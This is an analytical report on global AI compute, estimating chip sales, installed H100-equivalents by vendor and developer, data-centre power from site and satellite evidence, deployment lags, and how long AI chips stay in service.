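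The students concluded with over 95 percent confidence that the model wrongly describes how developers chose the length of their training runs. That seems right for the runs they studied, but those runs are weak evidence about leading developers. Even their group of large runs had a minimum size of 10²⁰ FLOP, and Llama 3 405B used several hundred thousand times as much. The students also assumed 30 percent utilisation for every run and often used list prices.

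Using an old chip can make economic sense. The model counts the chips' full purchase price as a cost of a single run, but for a developer that already owns A100s, the only costs are electricity and the value of whatever else the chips could have been doing. New chips may also be poor value at first. *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reports that the H100 cost so much more than the A100 that it offered little improvement in performance relative to total cost of ownership.

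The chip ages the students found roughly match the frontier records. If a design first appears in a leading model about 14 months after release and last appears after 3.9 years, the midpoint is 2.5 years. The two datasets cover very different kinds of training run, so the close match is partly luck, but both are evidence against assuming that every run uses the newest generation of chips.

### Less disclosure, and more of it from the seller

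Evidence of this kind has become harder to collect. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation of about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. They found no sign of which chips had trained more than 40 percent of the models. About as many showed signs of Nvidia hardware, but one of the signals was CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which runs on every generation of its chips and so can't be used to tell an A100 from an H100.

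Closed models are less well documented. Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch AI has training hardware for only 38 percent of the closed models in its database of notable models. They also write that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses which hardware trained which model. That claim is slightly overstated for OpenAI, which had named the GB200 for GPT-5.3-Codex four months earlier. But OpenAI is often vaguer. In a passage about GPT-5.2 quoted by Wccftech, it said only that chips "including H100, H200, and GB200-NVL72" underpin its training infrastructure. Nvidia describes GPT-5.5 as running on GB200 systems, but a model can run on different chips from those it was trained on.

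More of the information now comes from the company selling the chips. The Next Web (2026) reported that Huang named Astra's hardware in a reply on X to the head of the company that built the Abilene site. Such posts are easy to misreport. PC Gamer, for example, took Huang's figure of 100,000 to mean server racks, which would be over seven million chips at 72 per rack.

This change should affect estimates of frontier lifespan more than estimates of release-to-training lag. The lags should remain fairly easy to estimate, because Nvidia has a commercial reason to announce the first important model trained on a new generation of chips. New estimates of frontier lifespan will probably be too short, because nobody has much reason to announce the last model trained on an old generation. The seven-month rule makes this worse, because if developers name the chips for only half as many models, the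 gaps between known training runs on a chip roughly double, and a chip that is still in regular use can look finished.

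## Sales data: estimating the installed base by chip generation

Training records only cover models whose developers name their chips. Sales data give a fuller picture of how many chips exist in each generation, because chip vendors have to report their revenue. But vendors rarely say how many chips they sold, so analysts have to estimate unit sales from that revenue. Many of the figures in this field come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset that counts chips when the vendor delivers them.

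### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports quarterly revenue from data-centre "compute", which means chips and the hardware sold with them but not networking equipment. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI splits this revenue between chip models based on what Nvidia's managers say about each product when they present the results, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

The fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025 is a good example because it includes the first Blackwell sales. Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of such revenue comes from hardware, which is $99.2 billion at the midpoint. Nvidia said that Blackwell brought in $11 billion. The H20, a much slower Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China, accounted for about 13 percent of revenue, and the H100 and H200 accounted for the rest. The prices below are the midpoints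 of Epoch AI's ranges.

| Product | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.16 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 0.75 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate for H100s and H200s in calendar 2024, almost the same period, is also 2.67 million, so using midpoints loses little accuracy. Blackwell accounted for 11 percent of the hardware revenue but 21 percent of the H100e, because a dollar spent on it bought nearly twice as much rated speed. An error in the revenue split therefore changes the estimated total as well as the mix. Each billion dollars of Blackwell revenue wrongly assigned to Hopper lowers that total by about 33,000 H100e.

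Prices are harder to determine than revenue. Reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some are for the chip alone and others are for a chip's share of a complete server. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server sold for 38 percent more than the chips inside it. Most buyers bought their servers from other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, so Nvidia received little of that premium. Epoch AI allows for the premium by using wide price ranges, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024 and $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200.

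Random sampling turns these ranges into a range for the number of chips. A program draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates the number of chips and repeats this many times. The median of the results is the estimate, and the middle 90 percent form the interval. In the example, the price range alone gives between 2.35 and 3.0 million H100s and H200s. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates 791,000, with an interval of 676,000 to 930,000. Adding up many quarters doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise, because if Epoch AI has overestimated a chip's price, it has probably done so in every quarter.

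### Comparison with Nvidia's own count

In late 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October of that year. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, 8 percent more than Nvidia's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwells, 15 percent fewer.

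The near match on Hopper isn't an independent test of the model, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. The revenue figures are also further apart. Huang said that those 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, whereas the model assigns Hopper about $126 billion, enough for 5 million chips at Huang's average price. Some of the extra revenue may have come from server parts, software or the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip that the model ignores. Epoch AI may also have assigned too little revenue to the A100 and Blackwell, and Huang was clearly using round numbers.

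The Blackwell gap is too large to be explained by rounding. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, set Blackwell's price too high, or underestimated the share of cheaper versions, such as the B100 and the standalone B200. Misassigned revenue probably can't account for the whole gap. At the model's average price of about $39,000, the missing 460,000 Blackwells would have cost $18 billion. That is roughly the model's total revenue estimate for H100s and H200s sold from January to October 2025, but Nvidia was still selling those chips, and their sales rose in one quarter of that year.

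An average Blackwell price of about $33,000 would close the gap without reassigning any revenue. That price seems plausible because the bank HSBC estimated that a GB200 rack cost only $36,000 per chip, including its networking equipment. If Nvidia's counts are right and the extra Blackwells are as fast as the others, correcting the counts for both generations would raise the estimate of Nvidia's total H100e by 7 or 8 percent.

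### Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese designers

Google designs its TPUs but buys them through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue. In 2025, Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI hardware. About 65 percent came from custom chips, and Google probably accounted for around 90 percent of that, or roughly $12 billion. To estimate the price of a TPU, Epoch AI adds up the cost of its silicon, memory and packaging, and allows for Broadcom's profit margin of about 60 percent. The result is $4,100 for the v6e and $12,000 for the newer and faster v7. One research firm put the v7 at $8,000, which would mean the same revenue represents 50 percent more chips.

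Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The number of chips had grown by about 65 percent since the second quarter, and their total H100e had doubled. Epoch AI estimates that Google received almost as many TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, about 780,000, but most were v6e chips and together they supplied only 0.8 million H100e. The combined rated speed of a quarter's chips therefore grew 2.5-fold over the year.

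Amazon's chips have been the hardest to estimate. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) concluded that Amazon had probably deployed 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. It counted about 1.3 million chips in two large data centres that Amazon had built for the AI company Anthropic, and judged that these were about half of the total. In February 2026, Amazon disclosed a total of just over 1.4 million, well below this range. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's figure, which lowers the earlier estimate by about 740,000 H100e. The number of older Amazon chips made in 2024 is still uncertain, between 200,000 and a million, but they are so slow that this matters little.

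AMD reports revenue from its AI chips and its ordinary server processors as one figure. It said the AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for 2025 Epoch AI has to estimate their share of the combined figure, which it puts between 25 and 53 percent depending on the quarter.

Epoch AI has no revenue model for the Chinese company Huawei and relies on other analysts' counts. These differ on the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 for the year, and the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000. Epoch AI chose about 600,000, which puts Huawei's total for the year at 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bloomberg's figure would give only about 300,000 H100e, so the interval doesn't cover the full range of the sources. The rated speed of Chinese chips is also open to dispute. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, publishes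 its unit sales, which imply about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, or 29,000 H100e.

The next table adds up the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026, with Amazon's later disclosure and Cambricon included. The starting years range from 2022 for Nvidia to 2024 for most of the others.

| Designer | Starting point of the estimate | H100e sold, to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported compute revenue | 11.4 million |
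| Google | Broadcom's revenue | 3.1 million |
| Amazon | Amazon's count of its main chip | 1.1 million |
| AMD | Revenue that includes server processors | 1.0 million |
| Huawei | Analysts' chip counts | 0.7 million |
| Cambricon | Units in annual reports | 0.04 million |

Epoch AI says it is most confident in its estimate for Nvidia and least confident in its estimate for Amazon. Now that Amazon has published a count, the Huawei estimate is arguably the weakest, but it is small enough that a large error would change the world total by only a few percent.

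### Totals and growth

Epoch AI puts cumulative sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, with the last weeks of the year filled in. More than 10 million of these were sold in 2025.

In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the H100e sold each quarter and found that they had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90 percent interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. In October 2026, it reported slower growth since 2024, with quarterly additions growing about 2.5-fold a year and doubling every nine months.

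Both figures measure new capacity rather than total stock, and they differ mainly because they cover different periods. Only the earlier figure includes 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold as demand jumped after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Nvidia began selling the H100 in large numbers. Fitting the same trend to only the January table's quarters from the start of 2024 to September 2025 gives 2.7-fold. So growth had already slowed when Epoch AI published the 3.3-fold figure, and the newer data lowered the estimate only slightly further.

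Two quirks of the data also affect the 3.3-fold figure:

- **Late entrants.** AMD, Amazon and Huawei appear in the table only from 2024, which makes growth look faster. Epoch AI expected the effect to be minimal because these companies made less than 10 percent of chips in early 2024. In its own table, though, they supply 25 percent of the H100e sold in the first quarter of that year.
- **An incomplete last quarter.** Nvidia's figures stop in late October 2025. The trend through the whole table is 3.9-fold without the final quarter and 3.4-fold if that quarter is treated as complete, so the missing weeks may have pulled the published figure down.

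For a forecast, 2.5-fold is the better starting point, because the 2023 jump is unlikely to happen again from a much larger base. Even that could be too high, as Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin's first sales.

At the 2.5-fold rate, the total would have grown from about 16 million H100e at the end of September 2025 to about 43 million a year later. This extrapolation fits Epoch AI's statement in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

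### The installed base by generation

The January 2026 table lists Nvidia's sales by chip up to 26 October 2025. If no chips had been retired by then, the installed base would have looked like this:

| Generation | Chips | Share of chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100, A800) | 1.02 million | 11% | 0.32 million | 3% |
| Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | 5.92 million | 62% | 4.65 million | 41% |
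| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 2.54 million | 27% | 6.41 million | 56% |
| Total | 9.47 million | 100% | 11.38 million | 100% |

Most of the chips were Hoppers, but Blackwells provided most of the computing capacity. The H20 widens this gap because Nvidia sold 1.5 million of them, a quarter of all Hoppers, but each is rated at only 0.15 H100e. The A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for China, account for 18 percent of the chips but only 3 percent of the H100e. A forecaster interested in American developers should exclude them despite their small share of capacity.

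The mix of chip generations has been changing faster than it used to. An older Epoch AI series, which ends in 2024, suggested that a generation's share of Nvidia's total computing power drops below half about four years after its introduction. Hopper's share dropped below half in the third quarter of 2025, about three years after the first H100s shipped.

If Nvidia's total also grew 2.6-fold in the year after October 2025, everything sold by then would make up roughly 38 percent of the H100e in October 2026. The Hoppers in the table would supply about 16 percent of the total, and the A100s and A800s about 1 percent. Nearly all of the rest would be Blackwell, with a small amount of Rubin and some Hoppers sold after October 2025.

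Epoch AI's two series give different estimates for the A100. In the older series, Ampere chips supplied 21 percent of Nvidia's computing power at the end of 2024, while the newer estimates imply 7 percent. The older series includes A100s sold in 2020 and 2021, but these explain less than half of the difference in Ampere's total. It also implies about twice as many A100s as the newer series for the years from 2022. The choice of series matters less by October 2025, when the older figure would raise Ampere's share only from 3 to 7 percent.

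A count of known clusters gives a very different mix. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tallies Nvidia chips in data centres that it can identify from public sources. On 1 July 2026, it listed as deployed:

- 41,000 A100s;
- 461,000 Hoppers;
- 120,000 Blackwells.

These are 4, 8 and 5 percent of the chips in the sales table, which ends eight months earlier. The tally covers too small a share of chips to establish the mix of generations, so it can't support Air Street Press's conclusion that "Hopper is the installed base". Private fleets are harder to find than public supercomputers, and new sites take time to appear in such lists. The gap for Blackwell also partly reflects chips that had been sold but weren't running.

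### What the sales data leave out

The newer series omits chips sold before 2022. In its older series, Epoch AI estimates the A100s and V100s sold by the end of 2021 at about 330,000 H100e, which would add 3 percent to Nvidia's total for October 2025.

Epoch AI's data also leave out several custom and smaller designs, including Meta's MTIA and chips from Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, though most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI believes that all the designs it omits make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, partly because it thinks it would have heard about anything larger. The data also leave out Amazon's Trainium3, which went on general sale in December 2025.

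Consumer graphics cards are a smaller problem for estimates of training compute. Data-centre products bring in close to 90 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and gaming cards are poorly suited to large training runs.

Resale and smuggling change who has the chips but not the world total. The dataset records a chip when the vendor first delivers it and doesn't follow it afterwards. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. At about $35,000 per chip in a complete server, that would be around 90,000 chips, which is only 1 percent of those in the Nvidia table but would matter for an estimate of China's computing capacity.

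The dataset doesn't record retirements either. In Epoch AI's older series, the V100s' combined speed falls by about a quarter between 2022 and 2024. Sales can only add to the total, so that series presumably includes an assumption about retirement.

The sales figures limit how large the resulting error can be. Nvidia chips sold in 2022 and 2023 make up 22 percent of the chips in the table and 12 percent of the H100e. Even if owners had scrapped all of them by October 2025, the table would overstate Nvidia's installed base by only about 14 percent in H100e. If the total grew another 2.6-fold over the following year, the same chips would make up about 5 percent of it.

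## Power and site data: which chips are running

To find out how many chips are running, analysts need evidence about data centres, such as their electrical capacity, their cooling equipment and what their owners tell regulators, because sales data don't show whether a chip is in a warehouse or a working data centre.

### Measuring a data centre from outside

Chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, and large data centres keep the equipment that removes it on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI noted in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the chillers are so big that they are hard to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images to identify the type of cooling and count the units and their fans. It then estimates IT power, which is the power available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of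 cooling products.

The method works well at one of Google's buildings in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), close to the 212 MW calculated from the water flow stated in a permit. Where Epoch AI had only a less direct reference value, the model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of it. Errors at other sites are probably larger, because Epoch also used this reference data to help tune the model. Epoch expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

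Permits and company statements provide a check. Air-quality permits list the number and capacity of a site's backup diesel generators, although some owners install far less backup than the site's peak load. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, including cooling, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. A single document can mislead. In May 2025, the Memphis utility was supplying 150 MW of grid power to xAI's Colossus 1 site, according to the data vendor Cleanview. The site already had about 200,000 Hoppers, which can draw about 290 MW, so on-site generators presumably supplied much of the rest.

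Cooling equipment shows only that chips could run in a building, but thermal images from drones can help establish whether they do. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have 15.7 GW of IT power capacity, but such sites typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. A forecaster who treats electricity consumption as capacity will therefore count too few chips.

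Site evidence is partly independent of sales evidence. If an analyst overestimates the price of a chip, the sales-based count of chips will be too low, but the number of chillers in a photograph stays the same. However, converting a site's power into a number of chips requires knowing which chips it has. When the owner hasn't said, Epoch AI uses sales data to find which type the owner was buying a quarter earlier, and assumes the site has those. For xAI, Epoch AI's figures for the chips the company owns come from its analysis of the company's sites, so a match between those figures and the site analysis would not confirm either.

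### OpenAI: from gigawatts to H100-equivalents

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total power capacity over several years. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, nearly all of it rented. In September 2026, Epoch AI converted these figures into H100e in four steps:

1. **Interpret the disclosure.** The 1.9 GW is probably IT power. The model gives a 10 percent chance to the alternative, that it includes cooling, in which case the IT power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After allowances for rounding and other errors, the median is 1,950 MW.
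2. **Convert chips to power.** Network and other equipment adds about 14 percent to the power of the servers. An H100 therefore needs about 1,453 watts and a GB200 about 2,090.
3. **Choose the mix.** The model assumes that each year's new capacity matched what Nvidia was selling outside China about a quarter earlier. By the end of 2025, this gives roughly 1.5 Hoppers for every Blackwell.
4. **Add up the rated speeds.**

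The choice of mix has a large effect on the result, as a simplified version of the calculation shows.

| Chips in the fleet | H100e per MW | H100e from 1,950 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Hoppers only | 688 | 1.34 million |
| 1.48 Hoppers per Blackwell | 945 | 1.84 million |
| Blackwells only | 1,211 | 2.36 million |

The full model's median is 1.74 million, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The median is lower than the middle row's value, probably because that row leaves out OpenAI's remaining A100s, which supply much less compute per watt.

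Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the estimated rate of spending at the end of 2025 by the hourly price of an H100e gives 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. If spending grew smoothly, it had reached about $24 billion a year by then, which would imply a plausible price of about $1.70 per H100e per hour.

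The two medians are only 6 percent apart, even though rental prices and power ratings are largely unrelated. That is good evidence for the rough size of the fleet, but with intervals this wide, such a close match is partly luck. The test also wasn't quite blind, since Epoch read the 1.9 GW as IT power partly because the other reading gave a surprisingly low figure, just over a million H100e.

The two estimates differ more for the end of 2024. The spending estimate is 506,000 H100e (297,000 to 773,000) and the power estimate is 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000). The spending estimate is 32 percent higher, and rounding in the 0.6 GW disclosure could explain a difference of only about 8 percent. If spending grew smoothly, OpenAI would have been paying about $3 an hour for each of 384,000 H100e, but one-year H100 rentals had fallen to a little over $2 an hour during 2024. Perhaps OpenAI paid more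 than the market price, or its spending didn't rise sharply until well into 2025. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly, and because a yearly total is a poor guide to spending on a particular date.

This disagreement matters for a forecast because it changes the growth rate. The two methods give nearly the same size for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, but the fleet grew 4.5-fold that year by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method. One more year at those rates would bring it to 7.9 million H100e by the power method or 5.3 million by the spending method.

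### The other leading developers

The same project covers four other developers, including SpaceXAI, which is xAI's name since SpaceX bought it.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Starting point of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Power that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chip purchases |
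| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Power, as estimated by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chip purchases |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | Chip counts at the Colossus sites |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, well under half of what was probably running worldwide. The Google and Meta figures start from purchases, so they are not independent of sales. Much of their uncertainty comes from guessing the AI lab's share of each company's chips.

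The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of power. OpenAI had an incentive to understate its rival's capacity, so Epoch AI allows a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. About half of this power probably runs Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which supply about a quarter less compute per watt than the rest of the fleet. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20 to 80 percent would lower the estimate only from 1.30 to 1.11 million H100e.

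Site data support an estimate of this size. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, presumably all or mostly for Anthropic, and a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses had about 200,000. Anthropic rents other chips from Amazon and Google. Spending data fit the estimate less well. Anthropic spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025 but had about three quarters as much power, by the memo's figure. Cheaper chips and capacity that arrived late in the year would each explain part of this difference.

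### Evidence on the deployment lag

Epoch AI assumes a deployment lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one. For Google and Meta, it uses this lag to work out how many of the purchased chips were running. For OpenAI, the lag affects only the mix of chips. The best direct evidence on the length of the lag comes from a single cloud company, CoreWeave. In May 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that installation took about three months, from receiving hardware to earning money from it. By late 2025, it said this had fallen to "within weeks".

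CoreWeave's figures probably understate the full lag because they start when the hardware reaches CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out in a note that Nvidia may already have recorded the sale to a server builder. In that case, the full lag also includes the time needed to assemble and ship the servers.

The lag can also get longer, as it did in early 2025, when overheating kept many GB200 servers out of use after cloud companies had received them. Epoch AI knows of no comparable trouble with the GB300.

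Epoch AI says detailed evidence is lacking, so its range is a judgement rather than a measurement. Satellite images can't fill the gap, because they help to date when a site started operating but not when its chips were sold. The dates are also too imprecise. Even for the largest sites, Epoch AI expects one date in five to be wrong by more than three months, and three months is the length of the typical lag.

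The assumed lag nevertheless makes a big difference. It reduces Google's 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 3.42 million in operation, leaving about 1.56 million not yet running, nearly as many as OpenAI's whole fleet. It reduces Meta's total from 2.31 million to 1.72 million.

Google bought chips fast enough in 2025 that this many could be waiting. The waiting chips equal about five months of purchases at the year's average rate, or three and a half months if the largest deliveries came last. Excluding them hardly changes the growth rate, since the running fleet grew 3.6-fold and the owned fleet 3.7-fold.

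An independent test would need a count of the chips running at Google's sites. The Google sites in Epoch AI's June 2026 data add up to about 0.94 million H100e at the end of 2025, just over a quarter of the estimated 3.42 million. If the estimate is right, the rest must be in older, smaller or unidentified data centres. That is quite possible, because the database concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, but the site data can't confirm the estimate.

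Epoch AI starts from about 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Of these, 16 million were running by then if the lag between sale and operation is one quarter, or 12 million if it is two. The 4 million difference is more than twice OpenAI's fleet.

Data on known sites can't narrow this range either. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's running AI compute, with an interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch calculates the world total from sales, so using this percentage to test the lag would be circular.

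### Colossus 1 and 2

The two Colossus sites near Memphis are among the best documented because their owner has disclosed many of the chip counts. The sites' capacity grew in large steps.

| Date | Site | Chips added | H100e at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 more Hoppers | 200,000 |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB200s | 278,000 |
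| By November 2025 | Colossus 1 | 30,000 Blackwells | 276,000 |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 more Blackwells | 556,000 |
| By August 2026 | Colossus 2 | about 220,000 GB300s | 1,112,000 |
| By late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | further Blackwells | 1,475,000 |

The August figure comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which projects 1.82 million H100e for the first quarter of 2027. Some of the earlier dates are estimates. Three kinds of evidence about the mid-2026 expansion agreed well. According to Epoch AI, a company filing implied at least 830 MW of server power, the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power, and the power supply could support about 900 MW.

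Capacity at a single site grows in steps, so a smooth curve describes it poorly. Colossus 2 stayed at its initial 278,000 H100e from October 2025 until about April 2026, then doubled. A straight line between those dates would give about 420,000 H100e for mid-January, when satellite images still indicated the original capacity.

For a developer with few sites, the date when one phase starts running can change an annual estimate a lot. Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running at the end of 2025, and that phase equals 44 percent of SpaceXAI's estimated fleet. Misdating it would change a world total of 16 million by less than 2 percent. A single average lag is therefore reasonable for the world or for Google, but not for SpaceXAI.

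### The largest single site

Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, was the largest known AI data centre in August 2024, with about 80,000 H100e. Colossus 1 and sites of Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have since held the record, and by May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, with 760,000 H100e. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the records and found that they grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. When it varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, the estimate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

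The record for power capacity has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The remaining growth in compute, a factor of about 1.4 a year, comes mostly from chips that do more per watt. Because chips differ, the site with the most power may not have the most compute. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed New Carlisle at 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 at 946 MW, but New Carlisle's Trainium chips supplied about a quarter less compute than Colossus 2's chips.

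Known construction projects only partly predicted the next record. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100e in July, and no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. But by late November, Colossus 2 had grown by another third, putting it almost exactly on the fitted trend, which reaches about 1.45 million H100e at that date.

A site's capacity is an upper limit on any training run inside it. Developers often use much less, but they can come close to the limit. The Abilene site had about 250,000 H100e from late December 2025 until at least late March 2026. That equals about 100,000 GB200s, roughly the size of the cluster reported for GPT-6 Astra, so if OpenAI trained Astra there in those months, it used nearly the whole site. The largest site at the time had between 470,000 and 690,000 H100e. A forecaster who assumed the largest run filled the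 largest site would have overestimated the run's size by a factor of two or three.

### Were chips waiting for power or buildings in 2026?

The clearest sign of a bottleneck in 2026 comes from Colossus 2. On 19 January, Elon Musk announced that the site had reached 1 GW, which corresponds to 550,000 Blackwell chips. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. That would be enough for at most about 170,000 chips at full power.

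If the other 380,000 chips had arrived, most sat idle for months, since the site was still running only about 220,000 in April. But Musk may have been counting chips on order. Without delivery dates, the gap is evidence that he announced the chips early, but only weak evidence that chips sat idle.

Construction delays are also ambiguous evidence about which chips are running. Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025, but a company with many data centres can often install its chips somewhere else.

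Rental prices suggest that running chips were scarce. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that prices had risen by about 30 percent that year and that supply was tight. The rise could have come from vendors making too few chips or from customers being unable to get them running. High rents also give owners a strong reason to install chips quickly. A GB200 rented for about $3.30 an hour on long contracts in August 2025, so leaving one uninstalled for a month meant losing about $2,400 in rent, or 6 percent of its purchase price.

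Chip sales are the best evidence against a severe and lasting bottleneck, because such a bottleneck would eventually reduce them. Sales kept growing quickly through 2026, so it is unlikely that a large share of the chips sold in 2025 sat idle for a year.

Strong sales are much weaker evidence against a lag of two quarters, because customers might well accept storing one more quarter's deliveries for a while. The extra quarter of lag alone would have cut the world's running fleet at the end of 2025 from 16 million to 12 million H100e. A forecast should use one quarter as its central assumption but treat two quarters as a serious possibility, particularly in the months after a new generation such as Rubin goes on sale.

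## Failures, accounts and rental prices: how long old chips stay in service

A chip can leave service because it breaks, because it no longer earns enough to cover its electricity and upkeep, or because a newer chip would make more money with the same power and floor space, even though the old one is still profitable. Public arguments about how long AI chips last often confuse these reasons. They also tend to bring in the number of years over which a company spreads a chip's cost in its accounts, which isn't a reason to retire a chip.

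### Breakage

Published failure rates count interruptions, which don't necessarily destroy the chip. Epoch AI relies on two sets of measurements. Ostrouchov and colleagues followed the 18,688 Nvidia chips of the Titan supercomputer over six years and reported a mean time between failures of 2.9 years per chip. Meta recorded 268 chip-related failures while it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s for 54 days. That is one failure every five hours for the cluster, or one every nine years per chip.

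A run that links thousands of chips can stop when one of them fails, so engineers care about every failure, including those that a restart fixes. But only permanent failures reduce the number of chips in service. At Titan's failure rate, its chips would have failed about 39,000 times in six years. Unless the operators replaced every chip twice, some of the failed chips must have returned to service. Epoch AI therefore treats both figures as lower limits on how long a chip lasts.

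Meta's nine-year figure is also limited because it expresses a failure rate, not a life expectancy. Meta observed its chips for less than two months, so the figure can't show how they will wear in their fifth year. The same calculation, applied to the death rate of thirty-year-olds, would give a human life expectancy of about a thousand years. Titan's record is long enough to include ageing, but its chips were several generations older than the H100. Neither study covers the densely packed racks in which Nvidia sells most Blackwells.

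A chip's assumed lifespan has little effect on estimates of total computing power while sales are growing fast. Epoch AI assumes an average life of five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so about two thirds of chips fail between 3.5 and 6.5 years of age. It also tried averages of three and nine years. In every case, Nvidia's total computing power grew about 2.3-fold a year, and the total for early 2025 stayed between 3 and 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about 3 percent of all the H100e ever sold will have failed under the five-year assumption, and about 15 percent under the three-year assumption. Even if every failure in Meta's run had destroyed a chip, and chips kept failing at that rate, the loss would be 11 percent.

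The V100s' computing power declines in Epoch AI's older series partly because of these assumed failures. Epoch AI subtracts them from the total, along with the chips at sites that it knows have closed or switched to newer models, so the decline is not a count of scrapped V100s.

### What a depreciation schedule measures

When a company buys a server, it spreads the cost over the server's declared useful life. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if its declared life is four years but only $5,000 if it is eight. The longer declared life therefore raises reported profits even though the business is no better off.

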